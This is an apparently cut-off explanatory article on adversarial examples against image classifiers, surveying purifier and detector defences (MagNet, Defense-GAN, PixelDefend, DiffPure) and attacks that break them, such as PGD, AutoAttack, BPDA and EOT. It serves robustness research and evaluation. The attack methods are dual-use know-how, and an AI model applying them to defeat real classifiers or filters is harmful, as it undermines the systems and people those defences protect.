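# Defending classifiers from adversarial examples with an added model: purifiers, detectors and how to test them

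## Adversarial examples, attackers and the two jobs of an added model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard case involves an image classifier, a neural network that assigns pictures to a fixed list of classes. It may label a photo of a cat correctly, but label it a truck after an attacker adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Researchers described the effect in neural networks in 2013 and have looked for defences since. Some defences change the classifier, while others leave it alone and add a second model. This added model is either a purifier, which cleans each input before classification, or a detector, which flags suspicious inputs so that the system can refuse them.

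The practical worry is that an attacker can gain from a classifier's error, for instance by getting malware past a filter. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason to study adversarial examples, which applies even when there is no attacker. Random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a billion cases from one that never fails, because a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. A deliberate search for the worst case can find such a failure.

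In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an altered image x′ as adversarial if its distance from the original image x is small and the classifier's answer c(x′) differs from the true label c*(x).

### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows the mechanism with simple arithmetic. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with zero. A colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and the total for this photo is +3, which means "cat".

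The attacker may shift each input by at most ε = 8/255, about 0.031. They lower every input that has a positive weight and raise every input that has a negative one. Each product falls by 0.031 × 0.05, or about 0.0016. Ignoring pixels already at the end of their scale, the 3,072 changes together lower the total by 4.8, to −1.8, which flips the answer. The effect is this large because every shift moves the total in the same direction. If the attacker had chosen each direction by tossing a coin, the shifts would mostly have cancelled out, and the total would typically have moved by only 0.09.

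*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule for a linear model. If the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by at most ε can move the score by up to εmn, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays the same. In the paper's test on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, changes with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

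A deep network has no single list of weights from input to output, but it has a gradient, which gives for every input value the direction and rate at which the loss (a measure of the classifier's error) changes. Goodfellow and colleagues put the sign of the gradient where the linear model has the sign of its weights:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where L is the loss and y the true label. This is the fast gradient sign method. At the same ε it made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

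The nearly linear behavior to which Goodfellow and colleagues attributed networks' vulnerability does not fully explain it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks it measured were less linear along the line from an image to its adversarial version than in a random direction. The arithmetic above holds for linear models and is only a guide to what happens in deep networks.

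### Perturbation budgets and datasets

"Small" needs a number, the perturbation budget ε, and a way of measuring distance. Two measures dominate:

- ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one value: max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε.
- ℓ2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change: √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²) ≤ ε.

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. An ℓ2 budget limits the overall length of the change, so the attacker can distribute it unevenly. With ε = 0.5, they can shift a single value by half its range or all 3,072 values of a small photo by about 2.3 levels each. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 levels would give an ℓ2 length of 1.7.

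Most of the evidence on purifiers comes from three image collections, and scores on one can't be compared directly with scores on another. CIFAR-10 has small photos, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat and truck, and the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. ImageNet has larger photos in a thousand classes, usually with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. CelebA-HQ has celebrity portraits, and the classifier predicts a single attribute, such as whether the person wears glasses. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) allowed a budget of 16/255 on CelebA-HQ in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*.

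These budgets are a convention. Real attackers need not keep their changes small by either measure, and Carlini and colleagues call the set-up "highly limited". They defend it because it is precise enough to test, and because a system that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones. Passing such a test does not show that a system will withstand attackers who ignore the budgets.

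### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method takes one large step, and a deep network's loss can curve away before the step ends. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
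2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit (the projection), and keep it within the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Each step computes xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))), where Π is the projection. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 levels within a budget of 8. Seven upward steps would take a colour value from 100 to 114, but the projection limits it to 108.

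Because the loss surface has many peaks, PGD might stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found many separate peaks of almost equal height. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture encouraged people to treat PGD as a sufficient test, but later tests showed that PGD can fail badly on some defences.

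### Scores and attackers

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the whole defended system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated budget. True robust accuracy would be the share of images for which no permitted change causes an error, but nobody can search all permitted changes to a photo. An attack tests only some of them, so the robust accuracy it yields is an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can lower that bound.

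The threat model for a test specifies what the attacker wants, what they may change and what they know. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class. Untargeted attacks succeed more easily, so they are a harder test of a defense.

Papers describe an attacker's knowledge with terms ranging from white-box to black-box, but use them loosely. A white-box attacker has the classifier and the added model, including their weights. A black-box attacker usually has no weights and can at most send queries and read the answers. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), which combines a detector with a purifier, uses the terms more narrowly. Its attacker always has the classifier's weights, and the terms describe only what the attacker knows about the added part. A black-box attacker in this sense doesn't know the added part's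 weights. A grey-box attacker also lacks those weights but knows the added part's design, training data and settings.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. Hidden weights are a weaker secret because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example built against one model often fools another that somebody else trained on different data. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) calls this perhaps the most surprising property of adversarial examples. White-box tests are also more informative because they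 usually permit the strongest attacks and so measure robustness most accurately, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025).

Having the weights helps only if the attacker uses them well. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included one. To see whether the practice had worked, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, and they got past all of them. Many of the original teams had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the originals, mostly plain gradient descent with a better-chosen loss, but no single method worked on every defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded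 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### AutoAttack

A fixed, automatic test is still useful as a minimum check. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, the one that most later papers use. It runs four attacks and counts the classifier as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, halving it when progress stalls. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and searches at random with up to 5,000 queries per image.

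The two versions of PGD maximise different losses: the usual cross-entropy loss and an alternative from Croce and Hein. When a classifier is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein's loss divides the gap between the scores of the true class and its best rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so any such constant cancels. On one published defence, accuracy was 89.5% under the cross-entropy version and zero under the version with the new loss.

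For 48 of 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. For defences with random steps, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each point and dropped FAB, whose examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise makes them fail. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

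### Adversarial training, the alternative that changes the classifier

Adversarial training attacks the classifier while it is learning. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a contest between two optimisers:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for a change within the budget and E for the average over training images. In practice, PGD finds a damaging δ for each image against the current network, the training step adjusts θ to classify the altered image correctly, and the cycle repeats. With seven PGD steps per image, this takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a single fast gradient step, which takes less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets networks trained this way overfitted to that one attack and had no robustness to PGD.

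Their own CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8/255, reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images, so the protection lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Later classifiers score considerably higher. Unlike most other figures of its time, the 2017 figure held up, and the network still scored 44.0% under AutoAttack three years later.

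Besides the computation it takes, the main complaint about adversarial training is that the protection depends on the kind of change used in training. Nie and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 that kept 49.0% accuracy under those changes but 19.2% under ℓ2 changes of length 1.

### The purifier and the detector

An added model leaves the classifier f untouched. With a purifier g, the system's answer is

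f(g(x)), where g(x) ≈ x for a clean input.

The purifier should leave a clean image almost unchanged and make an altered one look more like a clean image. Many purifiers, including Nie and colleagues' diffusion-based DiffPure, use randomness, so they return a slightly different image on each run. For these purifiers, *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) defines the system's answer from the average of the class scores over that randomness, F(x) = E[f(g(x))].

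With a detector d, whose output is 1 for "adversarial" and 0 otherwise, the answer is

f(x) if d(x) = 0, and a refusal if d(x) = 1.

MagNet first uses detectors to reject inputs that lie far from normal data, then repairs the rest with a purifier, which Meng and Chen call a reformer. They count refusing an adversarial input as a correct response, which is reasonable for a spam filter but less so for a car that must act on what its camera records. Refusing a clean input is an error in both cases, so a detector's clean accuracy depends on how readily it rejects inputs.

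An added model can defend a classifier without retraining it, which is useful when retraining is expensive or the classifier belongs to somebody else. One purifier can serve any classifier that takes the same kind of image. A purifier such as DiffPure, or MagNet's pair, learns from normal images only, so its designers don't have to guess which attack will come. This does not guarantee protection, because a white-box attacker can treat the purifier and classifier together, f(g(x)), as one longer network and attack it like any other. When Meng and Chen did so, the attack fooled their reformer every time. They then trained many reformers and picked one at random at run time, which brought accuracy up to 80% against a grey-box attacker who could not predict the choice.

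### Gradient masking

PGD needs a gradient computed from the loss back through the classifier and the purifier to the original pixels. Suppose the purifier rounds each colour value to the nearest of eight levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the derivative of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. The whole gradient is then zero too, and PGD's steps don't change the image. This effect, called gradient masking, leads the tester to record a high robust accuracy even though the damaging images still exist within the budget and a search that doesn't depend on that gradient could find them.

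Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable, and they distinguish three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because an operation such as rounding has no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients come from random steps, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the gradient from the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in long chains of computation, such as a purifier that applies a network repeatedly, when the product of many derivatives becomes extremely small or large. A purifier can easily have all three problems at once.

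"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

They also list signs that a tester can look for:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
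- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change fail to reach 100% success.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not bring more success.

Any of these signs points to a faulty attack, but their absence is only weak evidence that the attack is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticize the trend of treating the list as sufficient proof of sound gradients, because some cases of masking show none of the five signs. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

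### BPDA: a stand-in for the missing gradient

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets round a purifier that blocks gradients. Its simplest form uses the property that makes a purifier usable in the first place, that g(x) is close to x. A function that returns nearly its own input has roughly the derivative of the identity function, which is 1. One step of the attack goes like this:

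1. Run the current image x′ through the real purifier to get z = g(x′).
2. Run z through the classifier and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z, which requires going back through the classifier only.
4. Treat that as the gradient with respect to x′, as though the purifier had been the identity.
5. Take an ordinary PGD step on x′ with it, project, and start again.

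Each step is slightly off, so the attack needs more iterations, but over many steps the errors matter less than the direction the steps share. The forward pass has to use the real purifier. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes against PixelDefend, a purifier built on a generative image model, the attack failed completely. When they used it only in the backward pass, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at ε = 0.031. The PixelDefend paper had reported 46% and had dismissed an end-to-end attack as too hard to compute.

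The stand-in doesn't have to be the identity function. For a defence that recodes each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros, Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp and reduced accuracy from 50% to zero. Combined with adversarial training, the same recoding had reached 80% accuracy. Their attack reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the recoding. The training had used a weak attack, and the network had learned to resist only that attack.

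### EOT: averaging over the randomness

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with random steps. If the defence draws fresh random numbers r for each run, a change that fools one run may fail on the next, so the attacker aims at the average over runs. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, and a handful of samples estimates it:

∇E[fᵣ(x)] = E[∇fᵣ(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f_{rᵢ}(x)

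At each PGD step, the attacker runs the defence n times on the same image, with new random numbers each time, then averages the gradients from the n runs and steps in the resulting direction. This takes n times the computation of a single run per step. With ten runs per step, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network to zero at ε = 0.031.

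Another of the ICLR defences resized each ImageNet photo at random and padded it with a random border. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of resizings. They called an attack over the wider range "computationally impossible". EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten trials.

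Many purifiers are both random and hard to differentiate, so attackers combine the two techniques. They run the real purifier several times, use the stand-in on each backward pass, and average the gradients. This reduced the accuracy of one set of ImageNet defences from above 60% to zero. Those defences rebuilt images either after randomly dropping pixels or from patches of clean pictures. The combined attack also became the usual test for purifiers, partly because computing exact gradients through a long purification process takes a great deal of memory. But BPDA is an approximation, and Du and colleagues warn that approximate gradients can weaken an attack enough to overstate a purifier's robustness.

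## Choosing a model to clean inputs: denoisers, GANs and energy-based models

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers tried most available kinds of image model as purifiers. Early purifiers repaired an image in a single pass through a network, and attackers could compute gradients through them without any special technique. Later ones used a search or a long chain of random steps. Some of these scored much better, but their scores were harder to check.

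### MagNet's autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden representation. Meng and Chen used one as MagNet's reformer. They trained it only on normal images, to minimize the reconstruction error ‖x − ae(x)‖². They assumed that normal images lie on a thin surface in the space of all possible images and that adversarial images lie off it. Since the autoencoder has learned to output only images on the surface, it should move a slightly altered image back onto it. The CIFAR-10 version had only three convolutional layers.

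With its detectors also running, MagNet lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.6% to 86.8%. Under an ℓ2 attack that reduced the bare classifier's accuracy to zero, MagNet scored 93.7%, counting rejections as correct. But the attack was oblivious, meaning that it assumed an attacker who didn't know about the defence and so targeted only the bare classifier. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) cites a finding that MagNet was less effective, even against oblivious attacks, when the attack limited the ℓ1 distance, which is the total size of the changes.

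MagNet reached 80% accuracy against a grey-box attacker by using eight autoencoders, which Meng and Chen trained together with a penalty for resembling one another. Accuracy on adversarial examples built against one autoencoder was above 90% when a different one cleaned them, but near zero when the same one did. Picking one at random for cleaning therefore gives about 7/8 × 92%, or 81%. The result depends on the attacker targeting one autoencoder at a time.

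Carlini and Wagner dropped that assumption in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. Without using the defender's weights, they trained 32 autoencoders and searched for a single change that would get past all of them, as reformers and as detectors. The attack made the classifier assign images to a randomly chosen wrong class 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 the average ℓ2 length of the change was 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the undefended classifier, so attacking MagNet required somewhat larger changes but still succeeded.

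### The guided denoiser

Low pixel error turned out to be a poor training goal. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) cleaned ImageNet photos with a U-net, an autoencoder with extra connections that carry fine detail from early layers to late ones. The network estimates the adversarial noise and subtracts it. When trained on pixel error and tested at ε = 16/255, it cut the average distance to the clean image from 0.044 to 0.016, but the classifier's accuracy was 13.8%, slightly below the 14.4% without any defence. The remaining noise grew from layer to layer inside the classifier, and by the top layer it was almost as large as without cleaning.

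Their solution was to measure the error at the top of the classifier:

L = ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁

Here x is the clean image, x̂ is the denoised adversarial image and f gives the classifier's raw class scores. Training changes only the denoiser's weights. It needs no labels, but unlike MagNet's training, it needs adversarial examples. Liao and colleagues made 210,000 of them from 30,000 photos, using one-step and iterative gradient attacks on three networks.

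With the guided denoiser, accuracy was 76.2% on clean images, 75.2% against perturbations of 4/255 and 69.2% at 16/255. The denoiser also transferred well between classifiers. At 16/255, a classifier reached 71.7% using a denoiser trained with a different classifier, compared with 72.9% using one trained with the same classifier. An entry based on the same method came first among 107 teams in Google Brain's 2017 defence competition. The cleaned images contained more pixel noise than the adversarial ones, so Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser worked partly by adding helpful perturbations.

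The guided denoiser paper concedes in a footnote that the "white-box" attacks in its tests were oblivious ones. It treats black-box attacks as the more pressing problem, on the grounds that white-box attacks are less likely in practice. Athalye and Carlini (2018) disagreed in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, arguing that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present. In their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks also tend to fail against black-box ones. The guided denoiser is differentiable and has no randomness, so they ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. With perturbations of up to 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, and the attack could make the classifier assign every image to a class they chose.

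### Defense-GAN's search for the closest generated image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a short random vector z, the latent code, into an image, while the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. APE-GAN, an early GAN purifier, used its generator like a denoiser, with the suspicious image as input. Carlini and Wagner defeated this defense every time by attacking the purifier and classifier as one network. The "cleaned" images were about a third farther from the originals than the adversarial images were.

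Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, kept the usual kind of generator, which never receives the suspicious image as input. They trained it on clean images, and at test time the purifier searches for the generated image closest to the input x:

1. Draw R random latent codes.
2. From each, take L steps of gradient descent on z to reduce ‖G(z) − x‖².
3. Keep the code z* that gives the smallest distance.
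4. Pass G(z*) to the classifier and discard x.

The classifier therefore receives only images that the generator can produce. If the generator has learned the distribution of clean images, it should be able to produce a close match for a clean input but not the attacker's pattern.

More search steps (L) improve accuracy on clean inputs, but a long search starts to reproduce the adversarial noise as well as the image. In one MNIST test with ten starting codes, raising L from 25 to 1,600 increased clean accuracy from 92.7% to 99.6%. Under a black-box fast gradient sign attack at ε = 0.3, accuracy peaked at 93.3% with 400 steps and fell to 90.8% with 1,600. The number of starting codes mattered even more. With L = 100, using twenty codes instead of one increased clean accuracy from 70.4% to 99.7%.

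Samangouei and colleagues reported accuracies of 91.6% to 98.9% on MNIST for four classifiers under a strong white-box ℓ2 attack, with L = 200 and R = 10. Under the same attack, accuracy at predicting gender from small celebrity portraits was 74.7% to 82.1%. They argued that white-box attacks would be difficult because an attacker has to send the gradient back through all L steps of the search, which becomes "increasingly prohibitive" as L grows.

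Athalye and colleagues avoided the need for a gradient through the search with a method they call reparameterisation. Instead of changing pixels directly, the attacker looks for a latent code z whose image G(z) is close to the original but misclassified. Because G(z) is already a generated image, a perfect search would return it unchanged and the classifier would misclassify it. In principle, then, Defense-GAN's accuracy is 0%. In practice the attack failed because the real search is imperfect. They recorded an accuracy of 55% on MNIST, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.005 that was normalised by the number of pixels and so can't be compared with the usual 0.5. The 55% is due more to errors in Defense-GAN's search than to its design, so a more accurate search could make the defence weaker.

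### PixelDefend

*PixelDefend* (2017) uses an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and so assigns a probability to a whole image. Song and colleagues trained the model on clean images. The purifier goes through the input value by value, replacing each with a more probable one close to the original. Staying close to the input preserves accuracy on clean images, which is 95% on CIFAR-10 in the comparison by Nie and colleagues, but it also exposed PixelDefend to BPDA. The 9% accuracy under that attack is for PixelDefend alone, and Song and colleagues also proposed combining it with adversarial training.

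### Energy-based models and Langevin sampling

An energy-based model gives every image x a single number, its energy U(x), and treats low-energy images as likely:

P(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it for images, but the method doesn't need it. Since log P(x) = −U(x) − log Z and Z does not depend on x, the direction in which an image becomes more likely is −∇U(x). Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the model generates, until the two are hard to tell apart.

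Generating images requires Langevin sampling, which Du and colleagues write as

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (η²/2) ∇U(xₖ) + η zₖ

where η is the step size and zₖ is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient term moves the image towards lower energy, and the noise term shakes it. To use the model as a purifier, Hill and colleagues (2021) started the chain at the suspicious image and ran it for many steps. The noise gradually drowns the attacker's pattern while the gradient keeps the image realistic. An endless chain would finish with a random image that had nothing to do with the input, so the number of steps has to be large enough to remove the pattern and small enough to preserve the class.

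Yoon and colleagues (2021) replaced the energy with a score model, a network s(x) that estimates the gradient ∇log P(x) directly and takes the place of −∇U(x) in the update rule. Training is simpler because it needs no generated images. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a clean image x to get x̃, and the network learns to output (x − x̃)/σ² from x̃, which points back to the clean image.

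Both purifiers did far better under BPDA with EOT than PixelDefend had under BPDA. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues list accuracy under attack as 54.9% for Hill's method and 70.0% for Yoon's. Their clean accuracy was 84.1% and 86.1%, about ten points below PixelDefend's.

These robust accuracies look too high given later tests. Nie and colleagues also ran Langevin sampling with the score model from DiffPure, their diffusion purifier, and attacked it with AutoAttack using gradients computed through the sampling. Accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 70.6% for DiffPure itself. They suggest that Langevin sampling did worse because it used only the scores for noise-free images, which are less reliable on altered images. They also tried adding a term that pulls the image back towards the input, but the best setting made that pull almost zero. In 2026 Du and colleagues, a team that included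 Hill, attacked an energy-based purifier with exact gradients and reduced its accuracy to between 6% and 8%.

### How much the choice of generator matters

These results are hard to compare because the datasets, budgets and attacks differ. Nie and colleagues ran a more controlled test on CelebA-HQ, attacking every purifier using BPDA with EOT at 16/255. One purifier was a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that encodes an image as a latent code and decodes the code back into an image. The other three used StyleGAN2, a GAN known for realistic faces, and differed in how they found the latent code. The first searched for it in 500 optimisation steps, much as Defense-GAN does. The second used an encoder, an extra network that predicts the code in one pass. The third started from an encoder's prediction and then searched for 500 steps.

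| Purifier | Glasses, clean | Glasses, attacked | Smile, clean | Smile, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 99.43% | 0.00% | 93.55% | 0.00% |
| GAN with optimisation | 97.76% | 10.80% | 93.49% | 3.41% |
| GAN with encoder, then optimisation | 99.37% | 26.37% | 93.68% | 0.78% |
| GAN with encoder | 93.95% | 75.00% | 90.55% | 40.40% |

DiffPure reached 90.63% for glasses and 59.12% for smiles under the same attack.

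The gap between 10.80% and 75.00% can't come from the type of generator, since both purifiers used StyleGAN2. It probably comes from how closely each purifier copies its input. The VAE and the two search methods copy an image closely, so they keep nearly all the clean accuracy but also much of the attacker's pattern. The encoder alone copies less closely, which lowers clean accuracy by several points but removes more of the pattern.

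The attack may account for part of the gap. BPDA treats the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, which is a poor approximation if the purifier doesn't reproduce its input closely. An encoder followed by a generator is an ordinary feed-forward network, so an attacker could compute exact gradients through it, as Athalye and Carlini did with the guided denoiser. The 75% is therefore best read as a loose upper bound.

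### Reasons for choosing one family over another

A purifier needs a model that produces realistic images without copying its input too closely. Poor image quality lowers clean accuracy because the classifier receives blurred or distorted pictures. Nie and colleagues consider low sample quality the main weakness of energy-based models.

GANs can produce sharp images but often fail to cover the data. In mode collapse, the generator leaves out whole kinds of image that appear in the training set. A purifier built on such a generator replaces an unusual but clean input with the nearest image it can produce, which may belong to another class. Samangouei and colleagues warn that a badly trained GAN hurts accuracy on both clean and adversarial images, and that the number of gradient descent steps (L) and random restarts (R) are hard to tune without knowing the attack.

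Randomness makes a defense harder to attack, but how much it helps depends on how much the runs differ. MagNet's random choice among autoencoders gave little protection because one change to an image could fool them all, whereas Langevin sampling adds new noise to the image at every step.

A denoiser or autoencoder needs the least computation, with one extra network pass per image. Defense-GAN took about 0.7 seconds to process a small greyscale image with L = 200 and R = 10, and Langevin sampling needs a gradient of the energy network at every step. Testers also need enough memory to compute exact gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classifies twenty purifiers by whether an attacker can differentiate them. It notes that the two energy-based ones may run out of memory, and lists Defense-GAN as differentiable despite its designers'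 2018 argument to the contrary.

Nie and colleagues chose diffusion models because these produce good images, cover the data distribution broadly and add randomness at every step, though purification is slow. Most later designers did the same. Of the twelve purifiers from 2022 or later in Wang and colleagues' list, eleven use diffusion.

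## Building a diffusion purifier: DiffPure step by step

DiffPure adds random noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The noise should hide the attacker's changes, along with some fine detail, and the diffusion model then fills in realistic detail. Nie and colleagues placed public diffusion models, which other groups had trained on ordinary images, in front of ordinary classifiers without training anything new.

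### The forward process: adding noise

A diffusion model has two processes. The forward process turns an image into pure noise in many small steps and involves no learning. The reverse process turns noise into an image and needs a trained network. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, write both as equations for a quantity that changes partly by rule and partly at random. DiffPure uses this version of the forward equation:

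dx = −½β(t) x dt + √β(t) dw

Here x is the image, with colour values rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Time t runs from 0 (the original image) to 1 (noise), dw is fresh Gaussian noise, and β(t) sets how fast the image turns into noise. Over a short step of length h, every value is multiplied by 1 − ½βh and receives noise with variance βh. The shrinking offsets the variance added by the noise, so values that start with variance 1 end the step with variance (1 − ½βh)² + βh, which is almost exactly 1. This is why the equation is called "variance preserving".

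In Song and colleagues' experiments, β rises linearly from 0.1 to 20, so β(t) = 0.1 + 19.9t. Nie and colleagues took their CIFAR-10 model from the Song group's public code, so the same values apply to DiffPure. With steps of 0.001, the standard deviation of the added noise is 0.01 at the first step and 0.14 at the last.

Nobody has to simulate the steps one by one, because many small Gaussian steps add up to a single large one:

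x(t) = √α(t) · x(0) + √(1 − α(t)) · ε, where α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds)

and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. By t = 1, √α has fallen to 0.007, so less than 1% of the image's original contrast remains.

### The score model

Reversing the process requires the score, ∇log pₜ(x), which gives the direction in which a noisy image becomes more likely. Here pₜ is the distribution of images after noising for time t. Yoon's purifier also used a score model, but it ran Langevin sampling, whereas a diffusion model's network takes t as a second input and estimates the score at each noise level as the noise is removed.

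Nobody can write down pₜ for photos. Training gets round this by having the network guess noise that the trainer has just added:

1. Pick a clean photo x(0), a random time t and random noise ε.
2. Compute the noisy image x(t) from the formula above.
3. Give x(t) and t to the network, which outputs its estimate ε_θ of the noise.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x(t), t)‖².

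The noise estimate ε_θ(x, t) gives the score s(x, t) = −ε_θ(x, t) / √(1 − α(t)). The minus sign makes the score point in the opposite direction to the estimated noise.

The conversion works because the network is trained to minimize squared error. Many different clean photos could have led to the same noisy image, so the network can't recover the exact noise. Its error is smallest when it predicts the average noise over all those photos, weighted by how probable each photo is given the noisy image. That average, rescaled as above, equals the score of the noisy distribution. With enough data and a large enough network, the rescaled prediction therefore approaches the true score.

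### The reverse process: removing noise

The mathematical result behind the reverse process dates from 1982: a diffusion process run backwards in time is itself a diffusion process. For the forward equation above, the reverse is

dx = −½β(t) [x + 2s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw̄

with time running down from 1 to 0, so that dt is negative, and dw̄ again standing for fresh noise. A computer solves it in short steps of length h:

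x(t − h) = x(t) + ½βh · x(t) + βh · s(x(t), t) + √(βh) · z

The term ½βh · x(t) undoes the forward shrinking, the score term moves the image towards more likely ones, and the last term adds new Gaussian noise z. Once the forward process is fixed, the score is the only unknown in this equation, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out. If the score is exact, the images at each time t have the same distribution in the forward and reverse processes, so a reverse run that starts from pure noise ends with a new, realistic image.

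Denoising doesn't have to add noise at each step. Song and colleagues also derive a deterministic version, dx = −½β(t) [x + s(x, t)] dt, which halves the score term and leaves out the noise. It gives the same distribution of images at every time as the noisy version, but each starting point leads to exactly one result. The two versions work about equally well for generating images, but they scored very differently in Nie and colleagues' tests of purifiers.

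### The DiffPure procedure

Image generation starts from pure noise at t = 1. DiffPure starts part of the way along, at a diffusion time t* where the image is still recognisable:

1. Rescale the input x_adv to the range from −1 to 1. Clean images go through the same procedure, since the defender doesn't know which inputs an attacker has altered.
2. Draw noise ε and jump directly to x(t*) = √α(t*) · x_adv + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε.
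3. Solve the reverse equation from t* back to 0 in steps of 0.001. With t* = 0.1 this takes 100 steps, and each step runs the score model once.
4. Give the result to the classifier and return its answer.

Nie and colleagues checked the step size by cutting it to 0.0001, which hardly changed robust accuracy.

### A worked case

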